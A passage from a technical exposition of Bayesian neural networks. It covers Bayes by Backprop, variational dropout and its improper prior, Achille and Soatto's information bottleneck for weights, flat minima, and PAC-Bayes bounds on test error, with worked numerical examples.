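$$p(w)=\pi\,\mathcal N(w\,|\,0,\sigma_1^2)+(1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(w\,|\,0,\sigma_2^2)$$

The wide Gaussian had a width σ₁ between 0.14 and 1, and the narrow one a width σ₂ between 0.0003 and 0.0025. The narrow one keeps the penalty small for weights that stay almost exactly at zero, and the wide one allows large weights. For a weight with mean 0 and width 0.0025, the penalty is 5.5 nats under a single Gaussian prior of width 1, because the weight's value is so precise, but only about ln 2 = 0.69 nats under an equal mixture of widths 1 and 0.0025. Bayes by Backprop did about as well as dropout on MNIST with the mixture prior, but it did worse with a single Gaussian.

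### The width that training settles on

With a single Gaussian prior, the width of each weight's noise has a simple formula. Near a minimum, the data cost is roughly a parabola with curvature h, so noise of width σ adds hσ²/2 to it. The parts of the objective that depend on σ are then

$$\frac{h\sigma^2}{2}+\beta\left(\ln\frac{s}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where s is the width of the prior. At the best σ the derivative is zero, so hσ − β/σ + βσ/s² = 0. Dividing by βσ gives

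$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{h}{\beta}+\frac{1}{s^2}$$

At β = 1 this is the balance between the two costs from the coding argument. Increasing β affects the width in the same way as having less data, because the curvature h is a sum over the training examples and β divides it. The penalty also pulls the mean towards zero. If the data cost is lowest at w\*, the mean settles at w\* × h/(h + β/s²).

For a weight with h = 99, s = 1 and w\* = 0.5, setting β = 1 gives 1/σ² = 99 + 1 = 100, so σ = 0.10. Setting β = 10 gives 1/σ² = 9.9 + 1 = 10.9, so σ ≈ 0.30.

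| β | Mean μ | Width σ | Weight cost in nats | Signal-to-noise ratio, μ/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.03 | 3.07 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.10 | 1.93 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.454 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The width falls to zero as β does. Grosse and Ba explain in their lecture slides, *Bayesian Neural Nets*, that without the weight cost, the best q is a single point at the weights that fit the training data best. The last row shows the result of adding the full weight cost to a loss averaged over 50,000 examples. The weight ends up with as much noise as if the network had seen only one example, and nearly everything it had learned is gone.

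Achille and colleagues prove the version of this formula for a whole network, with a matrix of curvatures in place of h. It holds at a minimum of the loss and for small β, which keeps the noise where the parabola is a good approximation. At β = 100 the noise in the table is wider than the weight, and the loss of a real network would not follow a parabola that far.

The mean-field assumption adds a further error. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of two weights, with curvature 99. Each weight on its own looks tightly constrained, so independent noise gets a width of 0.10 on both, and the total penalty is 3.6 nats, excluding the contribution of the means. Correlated noise could leave the difference between the weights free, which would reduce this penalty to 2.1 nats.

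### Deleting weights that cost nothing

If a weight hardly affects the loss, its distribution drifts back to the prior. The weight then adds nothing to the penalty and its value is pure noise, so one can delete it. A simple way to find such weights is to rank all the weights by signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ, and take the lowest.

Blundell and colleagues set the weights with the lowest ratios to zero in an MNIST network with two layers of 1,200 units and 2.4 million weights, then tested the network without retraining it.

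| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, removing 95% of the weights added five errors, and removing 98% added fifteen. The weights' signal-to-noise ratios formed two separate peaks, and the cutoff for removing 75% of the weights fell between them.

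Graves had used the same ratio in 2011 and derived a threshold of about 0.83. Below it, zero is a more probable value for the weight than a typical draw from the weight's own distribution, so replacing the weight with zero should do little harm. In the speech network, removing weights with ratios below 0.5 left 22.3% of the weights and raised the error from 23.8% to 24.0%. Retraining the remaining weights lowered it to 23.3%. A cut at 2 left 11.5% and raised the error to 28.0% before retraining. Blundell and colleagues wrote that this earlier work had pruned at most 11% of the weights, but that figure is the share that remained after the harshest cut.

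The deletions are good evidence that much of a network's capacity goes unused, and they support the idea that a weight with a wide q holds little information. They are weaker evidence about memorisation, since MNIST labels are mostly correct and a network can predict them without storing individual examples.

### Reducing the noise in the gradients

Bayes by Backprop normally draws one set of weights for a whole minibatch, because a separate set for every example would be very slow. The examples then all share the same random error. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, split the variance of the estimated data cost into two parts. For a minibatch of m examples from a training set of N, it is

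$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}[L_i]+\frac{m-1}{m}\,\mathrm{Cov}[L_i,L_j]\right)$$

where Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of one example. A larger minibatch shrinks the first part but not the covariance, which comes from the shared weights. Beyond a certain size, extra examples hardly help.

Their solution, the local reparameterisation trick, uses a fact that Hinton and van Camp also used in 1993. If a unit receives inputs aᵢ through independent Gaussian weights, its total input is itself Gaussian, with mean Σaᵢμᵢ and variance Σaᵢ²σᵢ². The algorithm can therefore draw a separate total input for each example without drawing the weights. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. An epoch took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when drawing separate weights for every example.

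The gradient variance also fell. Kingma and colleagues measured it on an MNIST network with three hidden layers and minibatches of 1,000. The table gives the average variance in the top layer.

| How the noise enters | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| Separate weights for every example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 |
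| No noise | 2,800 | 59 |

The trick gives lower variance than even drawing separate weights for every example, because drawing a unit's input directly uses one random number instead of a thousand. Late in training, though, most of the variance still comes from the noise.

The calculation is exact only when each weight acts once per example. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at many places in an image, and recurrent networks apply them at many steps, so the noise in different outputs is correlated. For these networks, *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) draws one noise matrix for the minibatch and flips the signs of random rows and columns for each example. A zero-mean Gaussian is symmetric, so the flips do not change the distribution of the noise, and the gradient for each example stays unbiased. The flips also make the noise nearly uncorrelated between examples. For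 the 1,000-by-1,000 layer, this takes 2,000 random signs per example.

In tests of Flipout, the gradient variance with shared noise stopped falling at minibatches of between 100 and 1,000 examples. With Flipout it kept falling in inverse proportion to the minibatch size up to about 8,000. In Bayes by Backprop with minibatches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third as many updates as shared noise, but each took about twice as long, so training was about 1.5 times faster. Local reparameterisation gives less variance than Flipout in fully connected networks, where it is exact.

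### Variational dropout and its improper prior

Gaussian dropout multiplies inputs by Gaussian random numbers with mean 1 and variance α instead of switching units off. A dropout rate of one half corresponds to α = 1. If each weight gets independent noise, its distribution is Gaussian with mean θ and standard deviation √α|θ|. This is a learned weight distribution q whose standard deviation depends on its mean.

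Ordinary Gaussian dropout training reduces only the data cost, so it matches the variational objective only if the KL divergence does not depend on θ. Kingma and colleagues proved that only the log-uniform prior has this property. This prior gives equal probability to every order of magnitude, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 1 and 10. A weight of 0.5 with width 0.1 then has the same KL divergence as a weight of 50 with width 10, because both have the same number of significant digits.

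Once the objective includes this penalty, training can learn α too, and the method becomes variational dropout. The 2015 version capped α at 1 because larger values made the gradients too noisy. It worked best with the KL divergence divided by 3 (β = 1/3), which seemed to prevent underfitting.

Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the cap on α and gave every weight its own. They wrote the weight as θ + σε and trained θ and σ as separate parameters. In the earlier form, θ(1 + √α ε), the gradient for θ contains the factor 1 + √α ε, which varies widely when α is large. In the new form, that factor is 1. Both forms give the weight the same distribution.

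The penalty favours large α, so weights that the data do not constrain become almost pure noise. The program then sets every weight with ln α above 3 (a signal-to-noise ratio below 0.22) to zero. On MNIST, this left the small convolutional network LeNet-5 with one weight in 280 and an error of 0.75%, compared with 0.80% for the original. A larger network on CIFAR-10 kept one weight in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats variational dropout simply as a pruning method.

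However, training from random weights again deleted many weights before they had become useful. Molchanov and colleagues avoided this by starting from a network trained in the ordinary way or by raising β from 0 to 1 over the early epochs, much as Hinton and van Camp had done.

A more basic problem is that the log-uniform prior isn't a probability distribution. Its total over all orders of magnitude is infinite, which makes it an improper prior. Improper priors sometimes still lead to a sensible posterior, but Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, proved that this one generally does not. If a network gives the data some probability when a weight is zero, it gives them nearly the same probability when the weight is close to zero. The prior has infinite mass in that neighbourhood, so the posterior does too. Bayes' rule then gives no distribution for q to approximate.

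Cutting the prior off at a smallest and largest magnitude does not help. Hron and colleagues showed this with an example of one weight and one observation, where the posterior mean can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how the two limits move apart. They conclude that neither the Bayesian argument nor the description length argument explains why the method deletes so many weights.

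The training objective remains usable. Hron and colleagues showed that the KL term is, up to a constant, a smooth penalty that grows with μ²/σ². They suggest treating the method as ordinary training with a penalty, in which case β = 1 has no special status and dividing the KL term by 3 needs no justification. But the constant is infinite, so the KL term in variational dropout doesn't measure how much information the weights contain. It can show that one network's weights contain less information than another's, but it can't be compared in nats with the information in the training labels.

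Others have kept the idea and replaced the prior. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) uses a proper two-level prior with a finite KL divergence. Another variant, which *Bayesian Sparsification Methods for Deep Complex-valued Networks* (2020) describes, gives each weight a zero-mean Gaussian prior with its own learned width. The best width satisfies s² = σ² + μ², and putting this into the formula for the KL divergence leaves

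$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right)=\frac12\ln\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)$$

The weight with mean 0.5 and width 0.1 now takes 1.63 nats to describe instead of 1.93. Part of that reduction is not real, since the receiver would also need the prior width for every weight. Graves warned about this kind of prior, which has many parameters.

### Memory and computing time

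Every noisy weight needs two trained numbers instead of one. At 32 bits each, the small Inception network from the random-label experiments would grow from 6.6 to 13.2 megabytes. If the optimiser keeps running averages for each trained number, the memory for those averages doubles too. Blundell and colleagues found that an update took about twice as long as with dropout. They averaged the gradients over 1, 2, 5 or 10 draws of the noise, and each extra draw adds a forward and a backward pass.

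Noisy gradients also tend to lengthen training. Graves's speech network reached its best result after 384 epochs with learned noise and after 44 without it. Molchanov and colleagues needed only 10 to 30 extra epochs when they started from a trained network, though each pass through a layer took twice as long.

Graves found that running the network once with every weight at its mean works well in practice, so prediction can take little compute and doesn't need the widths. After pruning, the network may store far fewer numbers than an ordinary one. Some later optimisers reduce the resources needed for training by estimating the curvature h during training and setting the width from the formula, instead of learning ρ.

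## The information bottleneck for weights

Hinton and van Camp justified the weight cost by the length of a message. Achille and Soatto reached the same objective by identifying the part of the training loss that falls when a network memorises its data and adding a penalty for that part. Their argument adapts the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping the information a task needs and limiting the rest.

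Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced the principle with the example of recorded speech. A transcript takes up far less space than the sound and still holds every word. Which details matter depends on the task: someone who wants to identify the speaker needs the voice and not the words. Let x be the input, y the thing to predict, and z a shortened version of x. In its usual modern form, the method chooses z to minimise

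$$H(y\,|\,z)+\beta\,I(z;x)$$

Here the conditional entropy H(y|z) is the uncertainty about y that remains after seeing z, and I(z;x) is the information z holds about x. In the 1999 paper, β multiplies the information to keep, so it is the reciprocal of the β used here.

### From activations to weights

In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks learn to compress their inputs in the activations, the numbers that a layer outputs for one input. In their theory, as summarised in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), training first fits the labels and then, in a longer second phase, discards information about the input.

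Not all networks go through the second phase. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found no compression in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) add in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* that some networks generalise well without compressing, and that compression doesn't always come with good generalisation.

The information in activations is also hard to measure. An ordinary trained network has no noise, so its activations can hold infinite information about a continuous input. Researchers get finite estimates by sorting the activations into bins, but *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cites work showing that these estimates can reflect how the activations cluster rather than how much information the network has lost.

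Achille and Soatto applied the bottleneck to the weights instead.

| | Bottleneck on activations | Bottleneck on weights |
|---|---|---|
| What it compresses | One input x | The whole training set D |
| Where the compressed version is | A layer's activations z | The weights w |
| What it has to preserve | The label of that input | The training labels, given their inputs |
| Objective | Uncertainty about the label + β × I(z; x) | Data cost + β × I(w; D) |

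The training set can affect later predictions only through the weights, so limiting the information in the weights limits memorisation. A network can still memorise labels when the information in its activations is limited, because it can discard nearly everything about an image and output the memorised label.

### Four parts of the training loss

Suppose some unknown rule θ generates the data. Nature picks θ, draws inputs x, and draws labels y according to the rule. Training turns the resulting dataset into weights w, drawn from q(w|D). Achille and Soatto proved that the training loss, averaged over datasets and weights, is always the sum of four terms:

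$$\underbrace{H(y\,|\,x,\theta)}_{\text{intrinsic error}}+\underbrace{I(\theta;y\,|\,x,w)}_{\text{sufficiency}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\,|\,x,w)\,\|\,q(y\,|\,x,w)\big)}_{\text{efficiency}}-\underbrace{I(y;w\,|\,x,\theta)}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

- **Intrinsic error** is the uncertainty about the labels that would remain even for someone who knew the rule. Random labels have a lot of it, and clear photographs of frogs have almost none.
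- **Sufficiency** is what the labels reveal about the rule that the weights have failed to capture. It reaches zero when the weights hold everything the data can teach about θ.
- **Efficiency** is the loss from using the weights badly. It compares the network's predictions, q(y|x,w), with the best predictions anyone could make from the same weights, p(y|x,w).
- **Overfitting** is what the weights reveal about the labels to someone who already knows the rule. It is the only term with a minus sign.

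The proof takes two steps. First, the loss equals H(y|x,w), the smallest loss possible with these weights, plus the efficiency term. Second, learning the rule after the weights reduces uncertainty about the labels from H(y|x,w) by I(θ;y|x,w), while learning the weights after the rule reduces it from H(y|x,θ) by I(y;w|x,θ). The remaining uncertainty is the same in either order, so H(y|x,w) equals H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) − I(y;w|x,θ).

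A small example illustrates the terms. Someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it ten times. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The ten outcomes are the training labels, the toss number is the only input, and θ is which coin was picked. The table gives the terms in nats for three networks, ignoring a few thousandths of a nat for the rare cases in which ten tosses do not identify the coin.

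| What the weights store | Intrinsic error | Sufficiency | Efficiency | Overfitting | Training loss | I(w; D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 0.69 | 2.99 | 0 | 6.93 | 0 |
| Which coin it was | 3.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.69 |
| All ten outcomes | 3.25 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 | 0 | 3.94 |

The first network gives every toss a probability of one half. Its efficiency term is large because the ten tosses come from the same coin and so tend to agree, and a network that predicts each label separately cannot use that agreement without knowing the coin. The second network has learned everything there is to learn. The third reduces its loss by another 3.25 nats, entirely through the overfitting term. If it works as a lookup table, it does not help predict an eleventh toss.

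For the random CIFAR-10 labels, the intrinsic error is about 115,000 nats and there is no rule to find. A network can reach zero training loss only by raising the overfitting term to the same amount.

The overfitting term, however, can never exceed the intrinsic error, so it is zero whenever the rule fixes every label. A lookup table of 50,000 correct labels would have no overfitting by this measure, although it would have learned nothing general. Achille and Soatto use a substitute for the term that gives such a table a large penalty.

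### Adding the term back

The obvious remedy is to add I(y;w|x,θ) to the loss, which would cancel the gain from memorising. Nobody can compute it, because it depends on the unknown rule. Achille and Soatto therefore add something at least as large, the information in the weights:

$$I(y;w\,|\,x,\theta)\;\le\;I(\mathcal{D};w\,|\,\theta)\;\le\;I(w;\mathcal{D})$$

The first step holds because the labels are part of the dataset. The second holds because the rule can influence the weights only through the data. I(w;D) is therefore the sum of I(w;θ), the information the weights contain about the rule, and I(w;D|θ), the information they contain about the data beyond the rule. In the coin example, the third network's 3.94 nats consist of 0.69 nats about the coin and 3.25 nats about chance outcomes.

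The penalty therefore also falls on useful knowledge. Achille and Soatto argue that this is affordable because the two kinds of information grow differently. After 1,000 tosses, the identity of the coin is still worth only 0.69 nats, while the chance outcomes hold 325. A rule takes a fixed amount of information to store, and memorised labels take an amount proportional to the number of examples. The penalty weight then sets how strongly the objective favours the rule:

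$$\text{data cost}+\beta\,I(w;\mathcal{D})$$

At β = 2, the totals for the three networks in the table are 6.93, 4.64 and 7.88 nats, so the network that stores only the coin has the lowest. At β = 0.5 they are 6.93, 3.60 and 1.97, and the network that memorises the labels has the lowest. These two networks tie at β = 1, which is where Achille and Soatto predict that real networks stop fitting random labels. Above about β = 5.3, the network that stores nothing has the lowest total. This threshold rises with more tosses, because knowing the coin reduces the loss on the labels by more, while storing its identity takes the same number of nats.

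### An upper bound that a computer can calculate

The information in the weights is still out of reach, because calculating the average distribution q(w) would require training on every possible dataset. The solution is to replace q(w) with a prior p(w) fixed in advance. For any dataset and any weights,

$$\ln\frac{q(w\,|\,\mathcal{D})}{p(w)}=\ln\frac{q(w\,|\,\mathcal{D})}{q(w)}+\ln\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

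Averaging both sides over datasets and weights gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(w\,|\,\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(w))\big]=I(w;\mathcal{D})+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The left side is the average weight cost. The last term is never negative, so the average weight cost is at least the information in the weights, and the excess is the KL divergence from q(w) to the prior. The cost is therefore lowest when the prior is q(w), a result Tishby and colleagues stated as a lemma in 1999.

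The earlier weight that records a coin toss as +1 or −1, with noise of width 0.1, has a penalty of 2.31 nats but holds only 0.69 nats of information about the toss. The other 1.61 nats come from the mismatch between the prior, which has a single peak at zero, and the weight's actual values, which are near +1 or −1. Changing the width of the prior barely reduces this excess. Using a mixture of two narrow Gaussians at +1 and −1 as the prior would remove it.

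A second source of excess is harder to remove. To keep the calculation simple, the prior usually treats the weights as independent. The best prior of this kind is the product of each weight's average distribution, which Achille and Soatto note could be approximated by training the network many times. Suppose 1,000 weights all record the same coin toss. Together they hold 0.69 nats, but under an independent prior the penalty includes the toss 1,000 times and comes to 693 nats. Large networks probably contain a lot of this repetition, and the penalty applies to every copy.

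With this bound, the objective is the data cost plus β times the weight cost, which is the variational objective when β = 1. Achille and Soatto treat variational dropout as a special case. They also derive the same objective from a PAC-Bayes bound, which doesn't need an unknown rule or mutual information.

### How far the bound can be trusted

The inequality holds for the average over datasets, but for a single dataset the weight cost can be lower than the information in the weights. If the prior for the coin-toss weight is a Gaussian of width 0.1 centred on +1, the weight cost is zero when the toss is heads and 200 nats when it is tails. The average of 100 nats satisfies the bound, but someone who only saw heads would conclude that the weight held no information.

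Treating the one available dataset as fixed makes the mutual information zero by definition. Achille and Soatto say the theory is almost the same either way. Achille and colleagues later dropped the average. For a given dataset, β, prior and family of distributions, they define the information in the weights as the KL divergence from the prior of the q that minimises the objective. This can be computed from a single training set, but it depends on the choice of code, and it equals the mutual information only when averaged over datasets and only with the ideal prior.

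The excess can also be very large. Achille and colleagues built a model with a single weight so that they could compute the mutual information almost directly. The model had to estimate an unknown mean between −1 and 1 from a dataset of 100 numbers scattered around it. A wavy function mapped the weight to the estimate, so many different values of the weight gave equally good answers, as happens in deep networks. The information in the weight was about 4 nats, but its weight cost under the best Gaussian prior was between 4,000 and 5,000 nats.

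In a model with one weight, the weight cost and the real information differed by a factor of 1,000, so it is hard to interpret the weight cost of a large network as an amount of stored data. The weight cost can still be a useful penalty if lowering it also lowers the real information. Smaller training batches reduced both in the one-weight model, which is encouraging but weak evidence for networks with millions of weights.

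Achille and Soatto's proofs about flat minima and activations use a different kind of noise from the additive Gaussian of Bayes by Backprop. They multiply each weight by a random factor whose logarithm is Gaussian with variance α, and take the log-uniform prior. The bound on the information is then

$$-\frac12\sum_i\ln\alpha_i+C$$

The constant C is arbitrary because this prior is improper, so only differences in information between networks are meaningful, as in variational dropout. Achille and Soatto accept that any guarantee about test error is therefore empty. The upper bound and the decomposition of the loss hold for any q and any proper prior, including Gaussian ones.

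*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves that, for several simple two-class problems, any accurate learner must store information about its training data when examples are scarce. With only a handful of examples, each a list of d numbers, the minimum number of bits is proportional to d. This minimum shrinks as the number of examples grows. A penalty that pushed the information below it would reduce accuracy.

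Recent theory measures the information more directly in special cases. For very large networks, *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) gives a formula for the mutual information between a dataset and the weights of the network that generated it. If those weights can only be +1 or −1, the information cannot exceed ln 2 nats per weight.

For language models, *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* uses the mutual information between the trained weights and random facts, such as invented biographies. No general rule predicts such facts, so this quantity is closer to the overfitting term than to all of I(w;D). The paper argues that regularisation keeps this mutual information low, and that structured knowledge takes up much of the capacity that a model might otherwise use for random facts.

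### Flat minima

Ordinary training doesn't penalise the information in the weights, yet the networks it produces often generalise well. Achille and Soatto explain this through flat minima, regions of weight space where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

The idea comes from *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. For each weight, they ask how far it can move, with all the others moving too, before the training error exceeds a tolerable level. These distances are the sides of a box in the space of weights, and the information needed to describe the weights is minus the logarithm of the box's volume. A weight that can move by 0.1 needs 4.6 fewer nats than one that can move by 0.001. Unlike Hinton and van Camp, they did not need to choose a good prior. On a small noisy classification task, their method kept one hidden unit and switched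 off the rest, while ordinary networks went on to fit the outliers.

Achille and Soatto proved a version of this result for their own noise. If the data cost has curvature h at a weight w, then relative noise of variance α raises the cost by about hw²α/2. Balancing this increase against the penalty gives α = β/(hw²), so the weight holds ½ ln(hw²/β) nats, up to the constant. Reducing the curvature a hundredfold removes 2.30 nats. They bound the total information in all the weights by an expression that grows with the sum of the curvatures and the sum of the squared weights.

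They then cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends to end up in flat regions because its small random batches make the updates noisy. Achille and colleagues measured a related quantity, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the trace was much lower with small batches. It was also lower when the network learned only a few of the ten classes, as expected of a measure of stored information.

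### The reparametrisation objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that most definitions of flatness do not measure a property of the network's predictions. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 leaves every output, and so the test error, unchanged. But the curvature for the second layer's weights rises a hundredfold, and a larger factor can raise it without limit. For any such network that generalises well, there is therefore another with the same outputs at a very sharp minimum. Defining flatness by volume instead makes every minimum infinitely flat, because the region of nearly constant loss around it has infinite volume.

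The objection applies to the Gaussian weight cost as well. If one weight from each layer has mean 0.5 and width 0.1, their total weight cost under a prior with mean 0 and width 1 is 3.9 nats. After the rescaling, the first has mean 5 and width 1, the second has mean 0.05 and width 0.01, and their total weight cost is 16.6 nats, although the network's predictions are the same.

However, the penalty is part of the training objective, so training favours whichever of these equivalent versions has the lowest penalty. The penalty is less reliable for ranking networks trained without it. Dinh and colleagues also point out that the KL divergence, unlike flatness, does not change when the units of the weights change. If the prior changes units too, its width grows from 1 to 10 along with the weight, and the KL divergence stays at 1.93 nats.

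Achille and Soatto answer that flat minima have low information, but networks with low information need not be at flat minima, so a sharp minimum that generalises does not contradict their result. This is correct, but it means that we cannot infer high information from sharpness.

The objection applies only partly to their formula, because hw² does not change when w grows tenfold and h falls a hundredfold, though the bound built from the two sums does. For two weights of 0.5 with curvature 99, at β = 1, the formula and the bound both give 3.2 nats. If one weight is multiplied by ten and the other divided by ten, with the curvatures changing to match, the formula still gives 3.2 but the bound gives 11.0.

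Later work has mostly tried to fix the definition. Achille and colleagues add the stability of training to it. In their approximation, the information depends on how far the final weights move, relative to the curvature, when the dataset changes. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then replaced one training example and trained it again from the same starting weights. The final weights of the two runs were close together relative to the curvature, which suggests that the network had not memorised that example.

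Wang and colleagues estimate the information in the weights from the Fisher matrix, which makes the estimate independent of how the layers are scaled. In small networks trained on MNIST, the estimate rose quickly and then fell, both with ReLU units and with three other kinds. This two-phase pattern had not appeared consistently in activations. However, the estimate assumes that the noise has the same shape in q and the prior, which removes the terms for the precision of the weights. The remaining term measures how far the weights have moved from a reference point, weighted by the Fisher matrix, so it is an indirect measure of stored information.

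Two papers from 2026 continue to repair measures of flatness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses the Fisher matrix to define distance between weights. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) measures flatness after removing the network's symmetries, such as the rescaling of layers.

Josz (2025) observes in *On the geometry of flat minima* that there is still no agreed definition of flatness. For example, the minima of the function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ form the line x₂ = 0. The curvature is the same all along this line, but a step of size 1 perpendicular to it raises the function by 1 at x₁ = 0 and by 101 at x₁ = 10.

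Even a good definition of flatness might not settle whether flat minima generalise better. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, proved that flatness implies generalisation in some settings for two-layer ReLU networks. In other settings, some of the flattest networks did not generalise, and algorithms that seek flat minima sometimes found networks that generalised and sometimes did not. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) sees more support for flatness in the literature, since measures unaffected by rescaling have again shown a link between flatness and good generalisation.

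The dispute matters most for explaining why ordinary training works. A method that adds the noise and the penalty explicitly does not rely on flatness as evidence, because its objective includes the information in the weights.

### From weights to activations

Achille and Soatto's other claim is that a network with less information in its weights becomes less sensitive to irrelevant features of its inputs. They call such a feature a nuisance: it affects the input but is independent of the label, like the lighting in a photograph. If a layer's activations z keep all the information about the label y, then for any nuisance n

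$$I(z;n)\le I(z;x)-I(x;y)$$

For example, suppose the input determines which of ten equally likely classes is correct, so the label carries 2.30 nats. If the activations hold 5 nats about the input, including all 2.30 about the label, they can hold at most 2.70 nats about the lighting. Reducing I(z;x) while keeping the label information leaves less room for nuisances such as lighting.

The link to the weights is the noise. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so noisy weights give noisy outputs, and noisy outputs can reveal only so much about the input. For one layer with relative noise α, Achille and Soatto showed that the information per output is at least

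$$g(\alpha)=-\tfrac12\ln\left(1-e^{-\alpha}\right)$$

and at most g(α) plus a constant no greater than 1, which shrinks as the number of inputs grows. This figure includes a term for how much the outputs depend on one another, so more noise also pushes the outputs towards independence.

| Relative noise α | Information per weight, up to a constant | g(α), nats per output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
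| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 |

When the noise is small, removing one nat of information from each weight removes about one nat from each output. This result assumes uncorrelated inputs and roughly Gaussian outputs. For several layers, there is only an upper bound, set by the layer that passes on the least information.

To test the claim, Achille and Soatto placed ten 4-by-4-pixel squares at random positions on MNIST digits, with the positions as the nuisance n. They trained a convolutional classifier at several values of β and took the activations z of its last convolutional layer before the output. They then trained a second network to classify whether a set of activations and a pattern of squares came from the same image. The second network's confidence gives an estimate of I(z;n). If it does no better than chance, the activations hold no information about the squares.

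As the information in the weights fell, the estimated information about the squares fell too, while the activations kept their information about the digit. The trend supports the theory, though the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate. The theoretical bound is too loose to explain the result. Each layer contributes at least one nat per output, and the smallest convolutional layer had 9,408 outputs, so the bound could never fall below 9,408 nats, while the positions of ten squares hold fewer than 70 nats.

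They also trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as hair colour and expression, and a second network to reconstruct each face from the classifier's activations. At higher β, the reconstructions kept the attributes but had increasingly random backgrounds and hairstyles.

A trained network without noise is a harder case, because its activations often contain enough detail to reconstruct the image. Achille and colleagues therefore define the effective information in the activations as the information about the input that would remain after adding as much Gaussian noise to the weights as the objective allows at a given β. The activations may contain details that this noise would remove, but the network cannot be relying on them for its predictions. For small β, they showed that the effective information falls when the Fisher information of the weights falls. The argument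 uses additive Gaussian noise, so it is closer to Bayes by Backprop than the 2018 proofs are.

More recent evidence comes from ordinary weight decay, a cruder version of the weight cost. The 2025 paper *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* measured how much information networks' internal representations carried about the input beyond what the label required. It found that stronger weight decay generally made this excess information disappear earlier in training, although at the two strongest settings the drop came slightly late.

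## What the penalty guarantees about test error

A PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on a network's test error, based on its training error and the penalty on its weights. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard form of guarantee in learning theory. Achille and Soatto used a bound of this kind as the other starting point for deriving their objective. The bound applies to a single training set, and all its terms can be computed.

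### One bound, term by term

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in the late 1990s. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, use a version with better constants:

$$e(q)\;\le\;\hat e(q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\left(2\sqrt N/\delta\right)}{2N}}$$

Here e(q) is the average error rate on new examples when the network's weights are drawn from q, and ê(q) is the same average on the N training examples. The KL divergence is the weight cost. The number δ is the accepted risk that the training set is unrepresentative and the inequality fails. Making δ ten times smaller adds only 2.30 nats to the numerator.

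The theorem assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. It holds for every q at once, so it doesn't matter how training arrived at q.

Suppose a network has 60,000 training examples, a training error of 2% and a weight cost of 5,000 nats. At δ = 0.025 the logarithm is 9.9, and the square root is √(5,009.9/120,000) = 0.204, so the test error is at most 22.4%. With a weight cost of 500,000 nats, the square root is 2.04 and the bound is 206%, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

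The square root is wasteful when the training error is small. It comes from a sharper inequality, which compares the two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins:

$$\hat e\ln\frac{\hat e}{e}+(1-\hat e)\ln\frac{1-\hat e}{1-e}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\left(2\sqrt N/\delta\right)}{N}$$

There is no simple formula for e, but a computer can find the largest value that satisfies the inequality. The table gives both bounds for the example network.

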